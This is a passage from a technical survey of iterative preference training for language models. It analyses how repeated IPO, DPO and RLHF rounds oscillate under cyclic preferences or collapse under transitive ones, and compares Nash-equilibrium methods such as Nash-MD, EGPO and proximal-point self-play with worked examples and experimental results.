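The right angle produces the rotation. If answer 1 is slightly too common, its own win rate stays the same, because it ties with itself and its two rivals are equally rare. But answer 3's win rate rises, because it beats answer 1, and answer 2's falls, because it loses to answer 1. Once answer 3 is common, answer 2 gains because it beats answer 3, and then answer 1 gains again. For $\alpha < 1$, the uniform policy is the only one that another round leaves unchanged, so a policy that spirals away from it cannot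 settle anywhere else.

With majorities of 80 per cent, $a = 0.3$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the condition becomes $0.25 + 0.03/\beta^2 > 1$, which holds when $\beta$ is below 0.2. When $\beta$ is exactly 0.2, a small deviation keeps its size and turns by 60 degrees per round, so it returns to its starting point after six rounds. The table shows the results of the exact update from the same starting policy for values of $\beta$ on either side of this threshold.

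| Policy | Answers 1 / 2 / 3 at $\beta = 0.3$ | Answers 1 / 2 / 3 at $\beta = 0.1$ | Win rate against the previous policy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 30 / 30% | 40 / 30 / 30% | |
| 2 | 36 / 29 / 35% | 36 / 23 / 42% | 51% |
| 3 | 33 / 30 / 37% | 18 / 31 / 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 31 / 33 / 36% | 11 / 67 / 22% | 55% |
| 5 | 31 / 35 / 34% | 50 / 46 / 3% | 58% |
| 6 | 33 / 35 / 32% | 87 / 6 / 7% | 61% |
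| 7 | 34 / 34 / 32% | 23 / 1 / 77% | 69% |
| 8 | 34 / 33 / 33% | 2 / 18 / 80% | 58% |
| 9 | 34 / 33 / 33% | 0.5 / 88 / 11% | 70% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, every policy beats the one before it, so a developer who tests each new model only against its predecessor would see steady progress. But policy 9 loses to policy 6 by 68 per cent to 32. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes this as a general weakness of self-play, which relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. That assumption fails when preferences are cyclic.

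With $\alpha = 1$ the uniform policy is unstable for every $\beta$ and every positive $\lambda$. In that case we can follow the spiral all the way out. Let $u$ be the uniform policy. The update gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log \sum_i \pi_t(i)\exp\!\big(\lambda (A\pi_t)_i/\beta\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The terms $(A\pi_t)_i$ average to zero under $\pi_t$, because any policy ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the divergence grows every round unless the policy is uniform. With infinitely small steps, the policy would circle the equilibrium at a constant divergence, but finite steps follow the tangent and end up further out.

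Game theorists know this update, with $\lambda = 1$, as *multiplicative weights*. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all two-player zero-sum games the players do not stay near the equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet the theorem's assumptions, but the inequality above covers it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that a randomised version also drifts to the edge, where some strategy has almost no probability. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) points out that IPO repeated in this way therefore converges only on average, while its latest policy diverges. In the paper's tests on a synthetic three-answer game, only its own method, designed to remove the rotation, had a latest policy that reached the equilibrium.

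### Settings that guarantee settling

Chen and colleagues also prove that the process has a single end point, which it reaches from any starting policy, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|P - \tfrac12\| < 1.$$

Here $P - \tfrac12$ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the three-way cycle, the norm is $\sqrt3\,a$, or 0.52 when $a = 0.3$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the guarantee therefore holds only when $\beta$ is above about 0.52. When $\beta$ is between 0.2 and 0.52, a policy that starts near uniform returns to uniform, but the theorem does not cover one that starts far away.

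Much of this gap probably comes from the proof, which adds the lengths of the two parts of the update as if they pointed the same way, although they are at right angles near the uniform policy. The proof also uses the maximum sensitivity of probabilities to log-probabilities, 1/2, although the sensitivity at the uniform policy is 1/3.

For long lists of answers the guarantee becomes very weak. If we know nothing about the preferences except that there are $K$ answers, it requires $\beta > \lambda(K-1)/(4(1-\alpha))$, which is about 500 for 1,000 answers at the same settings. This dependence on $K$ is avoidable. Measure the distance between two policies by how much their log-odds differ on the pair of answers where they differ most. If this distance is $d$, the policies' probabilities differ by at most $d/2$ in total, so the differences between win rates change by at most $\lambda d/2$. The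 distance after one more round is then at most $(\alpha + \lambda/(2\beta))\,d$. The process therefore settles whenever

$$\beta > \frac{\lambda}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

however many answers there are. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ this means $\beta > 1$.

At the usual KL weights of 0.01 to 0.1, neither guarantee applies unless $\lambda$ is small, and a fairly mild cycle is enough to cause instability. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, majorities of 65 per cent are enough at $\beta = 0.1$, and majorities of 51.5 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$. In the 80 per cent cycle at $\beta = 0.1$, old data makes the uniform policy stable again if more than half of the compared answers come from the fixed source.

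### A clear order leads to concentration

Strongly transitive preferences contain no cycle for the policy to follow. A higher-ranked answer's win rate is at least as high as a lower-ranked one's under any sampling distribution, so the difference between their win rates never shifts the log-odds toward the lower-ranked answer.

If that difference stayed at a constant value $g$, the log-odds would approach

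$$\ell_{\text{ref}} + \frac{g}{\beta(1-\alpha)}.$$

Partly updating the reference therefore acts like a smaller KL weight, $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With only two answers the formula is exact, because $g$ is the majority's share minus one half, regardless of how answers are sampled. The table gives the long-run probability of the majority's answer at $\beta = 0.1$, starting from a neutral reference.

| $\alpha$ | 60 per cent prefer it | 51 per cent prefer it |
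|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With $\alpha = 1$ there is no finite limit. The KL penalty constrains each step but not the total distance from the original model, so a response preferred by even a 51 per cent majority eventually gets all the probability. It reaches 99 per cent after about 46 rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version for strongly transitive preferences in which every answer does strictly better than the next-ranked one against at least one opponent. If $\alpha = 1$ and some of the data come from the fixed source, the top answer's probability tends to 1. If $\alpha < 1$, every answer keeps some probability, but the others' combined share can become tiny as $\beta(1-\alpha)$ shrinks. Once the top answer has nearly all the probability, new rounds hardly change the mix of opponents, so the win rates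 stop changing and the policy settles.

Their bound on the top answer's probability contains an extra factor of $\lambda$, which wrongly implies that sampling from the current policy is a main cause of collapse. The policy still collapses with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, because every round multiplies the odds by the same factor. They also suggest that repeated rounds dilute the influence of the original reference, but for $\alpha < 1$, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ keeps its full weight in the limit. A reference that strongly favours a worse answer can therefore keep the best answer's probability down indefinitely.

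Repeated rounds can also change which answer wins. In the earlier example with five voters and three colours, one round of IPO on uniform samples favoured red over blue, even though blue is the Condorcet winner. If that policy supplies all the answers for the next round, with the original reference and $\beta = 0.1$, green almost disappears from the comparisons, and the new policy gives blue 70 per cent and red 29 per cent. Further rounds settle at about 64 per cent blue, 31 per cent red and 5 per cent green. Sampling from the current policy causes the rotation when preferences form a cycle, but here it lets the majority's choice win because it makes green, the irrelevant alternative, rare in the comparisons.

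Repeated training can concentrate a model on the highest-reward outputs even without a preference loss. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies models that retrain on their own outputs after people select which ones to keep. If the initial model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs, so they keep their original proportions while all others lose all probability. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to curators with different preferences. The limit still contains only outputs that maximise a single function.

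*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting reward signals to preserve diversity. This may not work for RLHF with $\alpha = 1$, where each round multiplies the odds by an exponential in the current score. Alternating between two fixed scores then has the same long-run effect as training on their sum, so the policy would still collapse onto the answer with the highest total, unless several answers tied for it.

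### The same process with DPO

DPO has no formula for its optimum when Bradley–Terry fails, but near the uniform policy Chen and colleagues can approximate it. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at an even split, so fitting a small difference in win rates takes a score difference four times as large. The rotating part of the update becomes four times as strong, and the instability condition for the three-way cycle is

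$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

In the worked example, DPO oscillates when $\beta$ is below 0.8, and IPO when it is below 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, a cycle of 54 per cent majorities is enough to make DPO oscillate. The same condition applies to RLHF if developers fit a new reward model to each round's comparisons, because RLHF and DPO share an optimum under these assumptions. If developers keep one reward model throughout, its scores rank the answers in a fixed order, and the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answer instead of oscillating.

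Chen and colleagues also prove that DPO settles, but only under a condition far too strict to help in practice. With four answers, a uniform fixed source and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$, the KL weight must exceed 256. Their collapse result for strongly transitive preferences extends to DPO, which ends with all its probability on the top answer when $\alpha = 1$.

DPO and IPO can converge to different policies. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that, when there are two possible answers, the two methods converge to the same policy only if annotators are evenly split between the answers.

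### Simulations built from human ratings

To see whether these patterns appear outside symmetric examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model-written answers, each rated separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets of four answers to the same prompt. For every pair in a set, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference between the two answers' ratings on that attribute.

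This produced 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones. The remaining 2,455 were neither and were left out. The exact update then ran for 3,000 rounds on each retained matrix, starting from the uniform policy, with half of the compared answers drawn from the current policy.

In the cyclic cases, they measured oscillation by how much each answer's probability varied over time. On average, oscillation increased as $\alpha$ rose or $\beta$ fell. For one matrix, the probabilities oscillated at $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.0625$. Oscillation varied widely between matrices with the same settings, as we would expect when the threshold depends on the size of the majorities. In the strongly transitive cases, the entropy of the final policy fell almost to zero as $\alpha$ rose or $\beta$ fell.

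Further runs varied $\lambda$ separately. More sampling from the current policy strengthened the oscillations but slightly increased the final entropy in the strongly transitive cases. The increase in entropy fits the corrected bound, in which $\lambda$ does not drive collapse. With DPO, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ largely determined the strength of the oscillations, and $\alpha$ made little difference.

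These are calculations with four probabilities, and no language model was trained. In the main runs, the preferences were known exactly. In a robustness check on two of the matrices, Chen and colleagues estimated each preference from five simulated comparisons. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, although the timing and size of the swings varied. But they drew the comparisons once and reused them in every round, so the check does not show how fresh sampling errors would accumulate.

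The cycles also come from how the matrices were built. Helpfulness may decide between A and B, correctness between B and C, and verbosity between C and A, which can produce a cycle even if every annotator would weigh the attributes consistently. The 118 cyclic matrices are therefore weak evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles, but they do show that the exact update often oscillates when there is a cycle of this size.

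### What trained models add

Rotation would be hard to recognise in a short training run, since a full turn takes six rounds at the threshold in the worked example. Benchmark scores also might not reveal it, because an average over many prompts can stay level while the policy rotates on individual ones. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method designed to explore poorly covered answers. The method did better on several benchmarks than the RLHF and Nash-equilibrium methods they compared it with, but this does not show whether any of the policies rotated.

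Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 rounds and compared both the best and the last checkpoints. Their method beat repeated IPO in more than half of the comparisons. We would expect this if repeated IPO rotated, but the method could also have won for other reasons. A more direct test would compare each checkpoint with several much earlier ones and look for losses like policy 9's loss to policy 6.

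Training can also appear to have settled because the model never samples the answer that would change its policy. This cannot happen in Chen and colleagues' theoretical model, where annotators compare every answer, however rare. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO, an iterative method that aims at a Nash equilibrium under a KL penalty, can stay a fixed distance from equilibrium until the number of comparisons reaches the order of $e^{1/(4\beta)}$. In their worst case with $\beta = 0.01$, INPO has at least a 90 per cent chance of making no real improvement within the first 1.8 billion comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is too weak to rule anything out.

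*DIVE* (2025) argues that preference training often reduces the variety of a model's answers and that this reduction accumulates over rounds. It proposes sampling more answers per question, pooling them with answers from all earlier rounds, and selecting varied training examples from the pool. Reusing old answers corresponds roughly to lowering $\lambda$. In Chen and colleagues' model, lowering $\lambda$ damps rotation but does little to prevent concentration, while a fixed reference policy and a larger KL weight do more to preserve variety.

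## Methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium: proofs and tests

When preferences form a cycle and a policy always gives the same answer, a majority prefers some other answer. A mixture of answers can avoid this. In the example with three annotators, an even mixture of A, B and C wins half its comparisons against any policy. Repeated IPO can circle around such a mixture without reaching it, so researchers have designed methods that reach it.

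### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues treat preference training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and an annotator picks one of the answers. The first player's payoff is the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, and the second player's payoff is $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The aim is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

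Such a policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any opponent. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The second player has the same choices, so it can also guarantee $v$, which limits the first player to at most $1 - v$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the second player can impose. Therefore $v = 1 - v$, and $v = 1/2$. If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The argument requires a finite list of answers and $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, but it doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model or transitive preferences.

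A mixed rival's win rate is the average of its answers' win rates, so to test a policy we need only compare it with each single answer. The *duality gap* doubles the best challenger's lead over one half:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = 2\max_y \big(P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\big).$$

The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the 80 per cent cycle at $\beta = 0.1$, policy 9 gave answer 2 about 88 per cent of the time. Answer 1 beats that policy in 73 per cent of comparisons, so the gap is 0.46.

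Unlike Borda scores, the equilibrium does not depend on which answers the annotators happened to compare. In the example with five voters and three colours, the equilibrium is blue whether or not green is on the list. Adding rewordings of an answer can split its probability among the different versions but cannot raise their total probability.

### When one type of annotator becomes rarer

Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium responds more smoothly than a reward maximiser to changes in the population. In their example, three types of annotator are indifferent between most answers, but each has one firm preference. Type 1 always picks answer 2 over answer 1, type 2 picks 1 over 3, and type 3 picks 3 over 2. Type 1 makes up $1/3 - \varepsilon$ of the population and the other types $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each. The majorities form a cycle:

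$$P(2 \succ 1) = \tfrac23 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad P(1 \succ 3) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}, \qquad P(3 \succ 2) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

At the equilibrium, every answer must tie with the mixture. In a three-way cycle, this makes each answer's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Answers 1 and 2 therefore get $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each, and answer 3 gets $1/3 - \varepsilon$.

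By contrast, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a reward model ranks the answers by their Borda scores, which are $\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$, $\frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$ and $\frac12$ for answers 1, 2 and 3. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore always gives answer 1 when $\varepsilon$ is positive and always gives answer 2 when it is negative, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

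A KL penalty smooths this jump. The fitted scores are close to $\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and 0, so, with a uniform reference policy, RLHF sets the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 at about $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Equilibrium, no penalty (answers 1 / 2 / 3) | Reward maximiser, no penalty | RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 / 38 / 23% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 67 / 9 / 24% |
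| 0.01 | 34 / 34 / 32% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 37 / 30 / 33% |
| −0.01 | 33 / 33 / 34% | 0 / 100 / 0% | 30 / 37 / 33% |
| −0.1 | 28 / 28 / 43% | 0 / 100 / 0% | 9 / 67 / 24% |

At $\beta = 0.01$ the switch is ten times as abrupt, and RLHF gives answer 1 about 67 per cent of the time when $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. So at common KL weights, a small change in who the annotators are can still change RLHF's output a lot, although the output does not actually jump in practice.

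Munos and colleagues consider the near-even mixture better aligned with the diversity of the population. That is fair when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, but the mixture's proportions do not match the sizes of the groups. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, type 1 is 23 per cent of the population but its favoured answer, answer 2, gets 38 per cent of the mixture, while type 3 is 38 per cent of the population and its answer gets 23 per cent. When type 1 becomes rarer, answer 2 beats answer 1 by less, so less of answer 3 is needed to keep the other two in balance.

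### The penalised game

Most practical methods aim at a version of the game in which each player pays for leaving the reference policy:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(P\pi^*/\beta),$$

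which is the formula for the IPO optimum with the policy itself supplying the opponents. Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, an algorithm has to search for it. In the colour example, it is the mostly blue mixture on which repeated IPO settled.

The penalty weakens the promise of winning half the time. Since the equilibrium has a penalised win rate of at least 1/2 against any rival,

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

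A rival policy that stays as close to the reference policy as $\pi^*$ does still cannot win more than half the time, but one that is further from it can. For example, a rival that always gives an answer to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.8. The bound guarantees that $\pi^*$ wins at least 36 per cent of comparisons with this rival at $\beta = 0.01$, but gives no guarantee at $\beta = 0.1$.

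### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard method for optimising over probability distributions. Each round with step size $\eta$ has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy, $\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}$.
2. Find every answer's win rate against the blend, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
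3. Multiply the blend's probabilities by $\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$ and rescale them to sum to one.

Ordinary mirror descent differs only in the second step, where the opponent is the current policy instead of the blend. It is also closely related to the repeated training that produced rotation. In the three-way cycle with majorities of $\frac12 + a$ and a uniform reference, one round of mirror descent multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about

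$$(1-\eta\beta)^2 + \tfrac13\eta^2a^2.$$

When the step size $\eta$ is small, the pull towards the reference policy reduces the distance to the equilibrium in proportion to $\eta$, while the outward drift grows only with $\eta^2$. The method therefore converges if the steps are small enough. With majorities of 80 per cent and $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta$ must be below 5. Repeated IPO with a fixed reference amounts to taking $\eta = 1/\beta = 10$, which is too large for it to converge.

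For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove a guarantee about the latest policy from any distance, not just near the equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

With a constant step size, this bound levels off at $2\eta/\beta$ instead of reaching zero. The reason is that the policy comes to rest where it is the best reply to the blend, and the blend is not quite the policy itself. Steps that shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$ remove the discrepancy and give

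$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 million at $\beta = 0.01$. The bound does not depend on how rare an answer is under the reference policy. Munos and colleagues contrast this with MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that uses the mirror-descent update. MTPO's latest policy also converges, but its speed depends on the reference policy's smallest non-zero probability, which is tiny for whole texts.

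Older methods such as fictitious play train each new policy to respond to the average of all earlier ones. Nash-MD uses only the current and reference policies, so developers do not need to store past models. In the version for neural networks, the current policy generates one answer, and an approximate blend of the current and reference policies generates another. A preference model compares the two, and the reward for the first answer is its predicted win probability minus the usual KL term.

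### Looking one step ahead

SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) and INPO are two widely used successors. SPPO drops the reference policy and multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times its win rate against the current policy. Under this multiplicative-weights update, the latest policy spirals outward, so the guarantee covers only the average policy. INPO keeps a penalty for moving away from the reference and replaces estimated win rates with a squared loss on pairs of answers. Its last iterate converges at a rate of about $1/T$ in the penalised game, but Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that the proof assumes the policies never move far from the reference, which is hard to verify.

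Their own method, EGPO, takes a trial step before each real one. If $\theta$ holds one number per answer, and $\pi_t$ is the policy that $\theta_t$ defines, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{trial}} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\pi_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\pi_{\text{trial}}.$$

The second step starts from the original position but uses win rates against the trial policy. When the policy rotates around the equilibrium, the direction of travel one step ahead points slightly inward from the current position. Near the equilibrium of the 80 per cent cycle, with $\eta = 1$ and no penalty, an ordinary step increases the squared distance to the equilibrium by 3 per cent, while a look-ahead step reduces it by 2.9 per cent.

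Zhou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium falls at least as fast as $(1-\eta\beta)^T$ over $T$ rounds. The step size $\eta$ can be at most $1/(\beta + 2K + 1)$ for $K$ possible answers, so the guaranteed rate slows as $K$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the largest allowed step size, the bound halves every 146 rounds for 10 answers and every 13,900 rounds for 1,000, and it is not useful when the answers include all possible texts.

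Noisy estimates of the win rates do not change this speed, but they add a floor of $4\sigma^2\log(3K)/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. With 10 answers and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the floor to 0.01 would take about 3,400 comparisons per answer in every step. The same algorithm also approaches an equilibrium of the original game if the reference policy is uniform and $\beta$ is tiny. Reaching a gap of $\delta$ then takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $1/\delta$. A uniform reference is reasonable for a short list of answers, but over all texts it would produce meaningless text.

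### Converging without a penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, remove the penalty. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, which also takes a trial step before each update, but reuses the previous round's win rates for it, so it needs one new set per round instead of two. They prove that the latest policy converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the original game after a "burn-in" period, provided some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability.

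Earlier work assumed a unique equilibrium, and its burn-in bound grew exponentially as the rarest answer's equilibrium probability $p$ shrank. The new burn-in bound grows like $1/p^6$, and the rate of exponential convergence afterwards is proportional to $p^3$. With 100 answers, $p$ is at most 0.01, so the factor $1/p^6$ is at least $10^{12}$. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight, and their simulations with 10 answers converged.

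The assumption that the equilibrium gives every answer some probability is restrictive, because every answer must then win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The assumption fails if there is even one answer that everybody dislikes, or if there is a Condorcet winner. The theorem therefore fits a short list of good answers that beat each other in a cycle, not the full range of answers a language model can produce. The experiments used only game matrices because the researchers lacked the resources to fine-tune a large model.

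### Policies that share parameters

All these proofs give each answer its own parameter. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) allows parameters that affect several answers at once. The paper starts from plain self-play, in which the policy generates two answers, an annotator picks one, and the policy is updated with a gradient step. This method has the same gradient as online IPO, up to scaling and clipping.

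Tiapkin and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for this method under two main conditions. First, the policy's gradient must be large wherever the policy is far from optimal against itself. Second, $\beta$ must be large enough that the policy's best reply does not change faster than the policy can follow. They do not know whether the second condition is necessary, but in their small experiments plain self-play did not improve steadily when $\beta$ was small.

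The *proximal-point* method removes the second condition. It divides training into stages, each starting from the policy the previous stage produced, and adds a penalty for moving away from that starting policy. The extra penalty makes each stage's game stable enough for self-play to solve. Once the policy stops changing, the extra penalty vanishes, so the final policy is still the equilibrium of the original penalised game. COMAL, which beat repeated IPO in the tests described earlier, also solves a series of penalised games, but it updates the reference policy itself and so moves towards an equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

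The number of sampled comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a single prompt. For policies that share parameters across prompts, it grows like $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. The condition on gradients is similar to the one that makes proofs about neural networks trained with PPO fragile, and nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model.

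| Method | Main assumptions | Game | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Each update solved exactly | Original | Average policy | Gap of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Nash-MD | One number per answer; exact win rates | Penalised | Latest policy | KL at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ |
| INPO | Policies stay near the reference | Penalised | Latest policy | About $1/T$ |
| EGPO | One number per answer; step size below about $1/(2K)$ | Penalised | Latest policy | $(1-\eta\beta)^T$, plus a floor if win rates are noisy |
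| EGPO with tiny $\beta$ | The same, with exact win rates and a uniform reference | Original | Latest policy | Gap of about $1/T$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Some equilibrium uses every answer; exact win rates | Original | Latest policy | Exponential after a burn-in |
| Self-play gradients (online IPO) | Large gradients away from the optimum; $\beta$ large enough | Penalised | Latest policy | Exponential with exact gradients |
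| Proximal point | Large gradients away from the optimum; any $\beta$ up to 1 | Penalised | Latest policy | About $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comparisons |

Nan and colleagues point out that most of these analyses assume the preference probabilities are fixed and known, whereas in training they must be learned from comparisons that are expensive to collect. Their method, ENPO, collects some of its answers from an opponent chosen to expose gaps in the data. They prove that the amount of data ENPO needs does not grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, whereas for INPO it can.

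### Models that can represent a cycle

To play the game, a trainer needs an estimate of $P(y \succ y')$ that allows cycles. The simplest *general preference model* is a network that takes both answers as input and outputs a probability. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model gives the true probability for every pair that annotators compare, regardless of how often each pair appears. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep such a model from round to round and add data to it, whereas the best-fitting reward model changes with the policy. With limited data, a general preference model will also be less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

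Comparing every pair among $K$ answers takes about $K^2$ evaluations. The General Preference Model (GPM) needs fewer because it represents each answer by a vector and computes the log-odds of a preference from two vectors. If the vectors are two-dimensional and have length one, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of 70 per cent.

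No fourth vector in that plane can beat all three, because it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help but that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score:

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{1-P(y \succ y')} = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{v(y)^\top W\, v(y')}_{\text{cyclic part}}, \qquad W^\top = -W.$$

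An answer with a high enough score beats every member of the cycle, and the cyclic part describes how the members fare against each other. In theory, the split between the score and the cyclic part is unique if the cyclic part averages to zero for every answer. In one trained model, the vectors averaged about $(0.13, -0.51)$ instead of zero, so the "cyclic" part probably also contained some ordinary ranking.

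### Tests on language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and asked a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the results. The best version of Nash-MD gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the blend:

| Opponent | Win rate of the best Nash-MD version |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 98.2% |
| RLHF | 59.8% |
| Self-play (no reference in the blend) | 59.2% |
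| Best reply to the supervised model | 83.7% |

Not all versions beat RLHF. Nash-MD with a weight of 0.75 won only 28.4 per cent of comparisons against it, and plain self-play won 48.9 per cent. Munos and colleagues say the comparison is not fair, because RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model, and the two may differ in quality. They also did not tune each method separately. The results contain a small cycle, in which RLHF beat self-play in 51.1 per cent of comparisons, self-play beat a policy built from averaged parameters in 51.2 per cent, and that policy beat RLHF in 51.0 per cent. These margins of about one point may be noise.

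Zhou and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, as the policy and a separately trained version of it as the annotator. The prompts came from a safety dataset. After ten passes, they picked each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference policy. EGPO's checkpoints won about 77 per cent of these comparisons, Nash-MD's won 73 per cent, and those of MPO (magnetic preference optimisation), another equilibrium method, won 70 to 72 per cent. EGPO won 53 to 56 per cent of direct comparisons with Nash-MD and 51 to 53 per cent of those with MPO. The same simulated annotator supplied the training signal and judged the results, and the experiment included neither DPO nor a reward model.

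They describe this annotator's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. This violates only strong transitivity, by about a point. The three policies still have a clear order, with no cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference.

Tiapkin and colleagues compared a practical form of their method, Nash Prox, with online DPO and online IPO on Gemma-3-4B. Nash Prox replaces the separate stages with an anchor that slowly follows the policy's parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model judged answers during training and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the final policies, so this is the cleanest of the three evaluations. Nash Prox beat online DPO in 53.4 per cent of comparisons and online IPO in 56.3 per cent, with margins of error of 1.7 points. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because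 the existing implementations would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

Huang and colleagues tested both their preference model and the policies trained with it. On RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick good answers from a set, the combined model built on Gemma-2B scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the better GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0, 70.1 and 70.1. They emphasise the result on questions with several equally good answers, where the larger combined model led by 74.5 per cent to 73.5. Scores there rise in steps of 1/102, so the lead is probably one question.

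They then trained policies with SPPO and with a variant that changes the preference model between rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the variant scored 46.8 per cent in the third round, against 40.9 for SPPO with Bradley–Terry and 42.1 for SPPO with GPM. The theorem behind the variant covers only the average policy.

### Cycles or fresh data?

These gains may come from training on fresh answers from the current policy rather than from handling cyclic preferences. Fresh data can also improve DPO without any change to the Bradley–Terry assumption.

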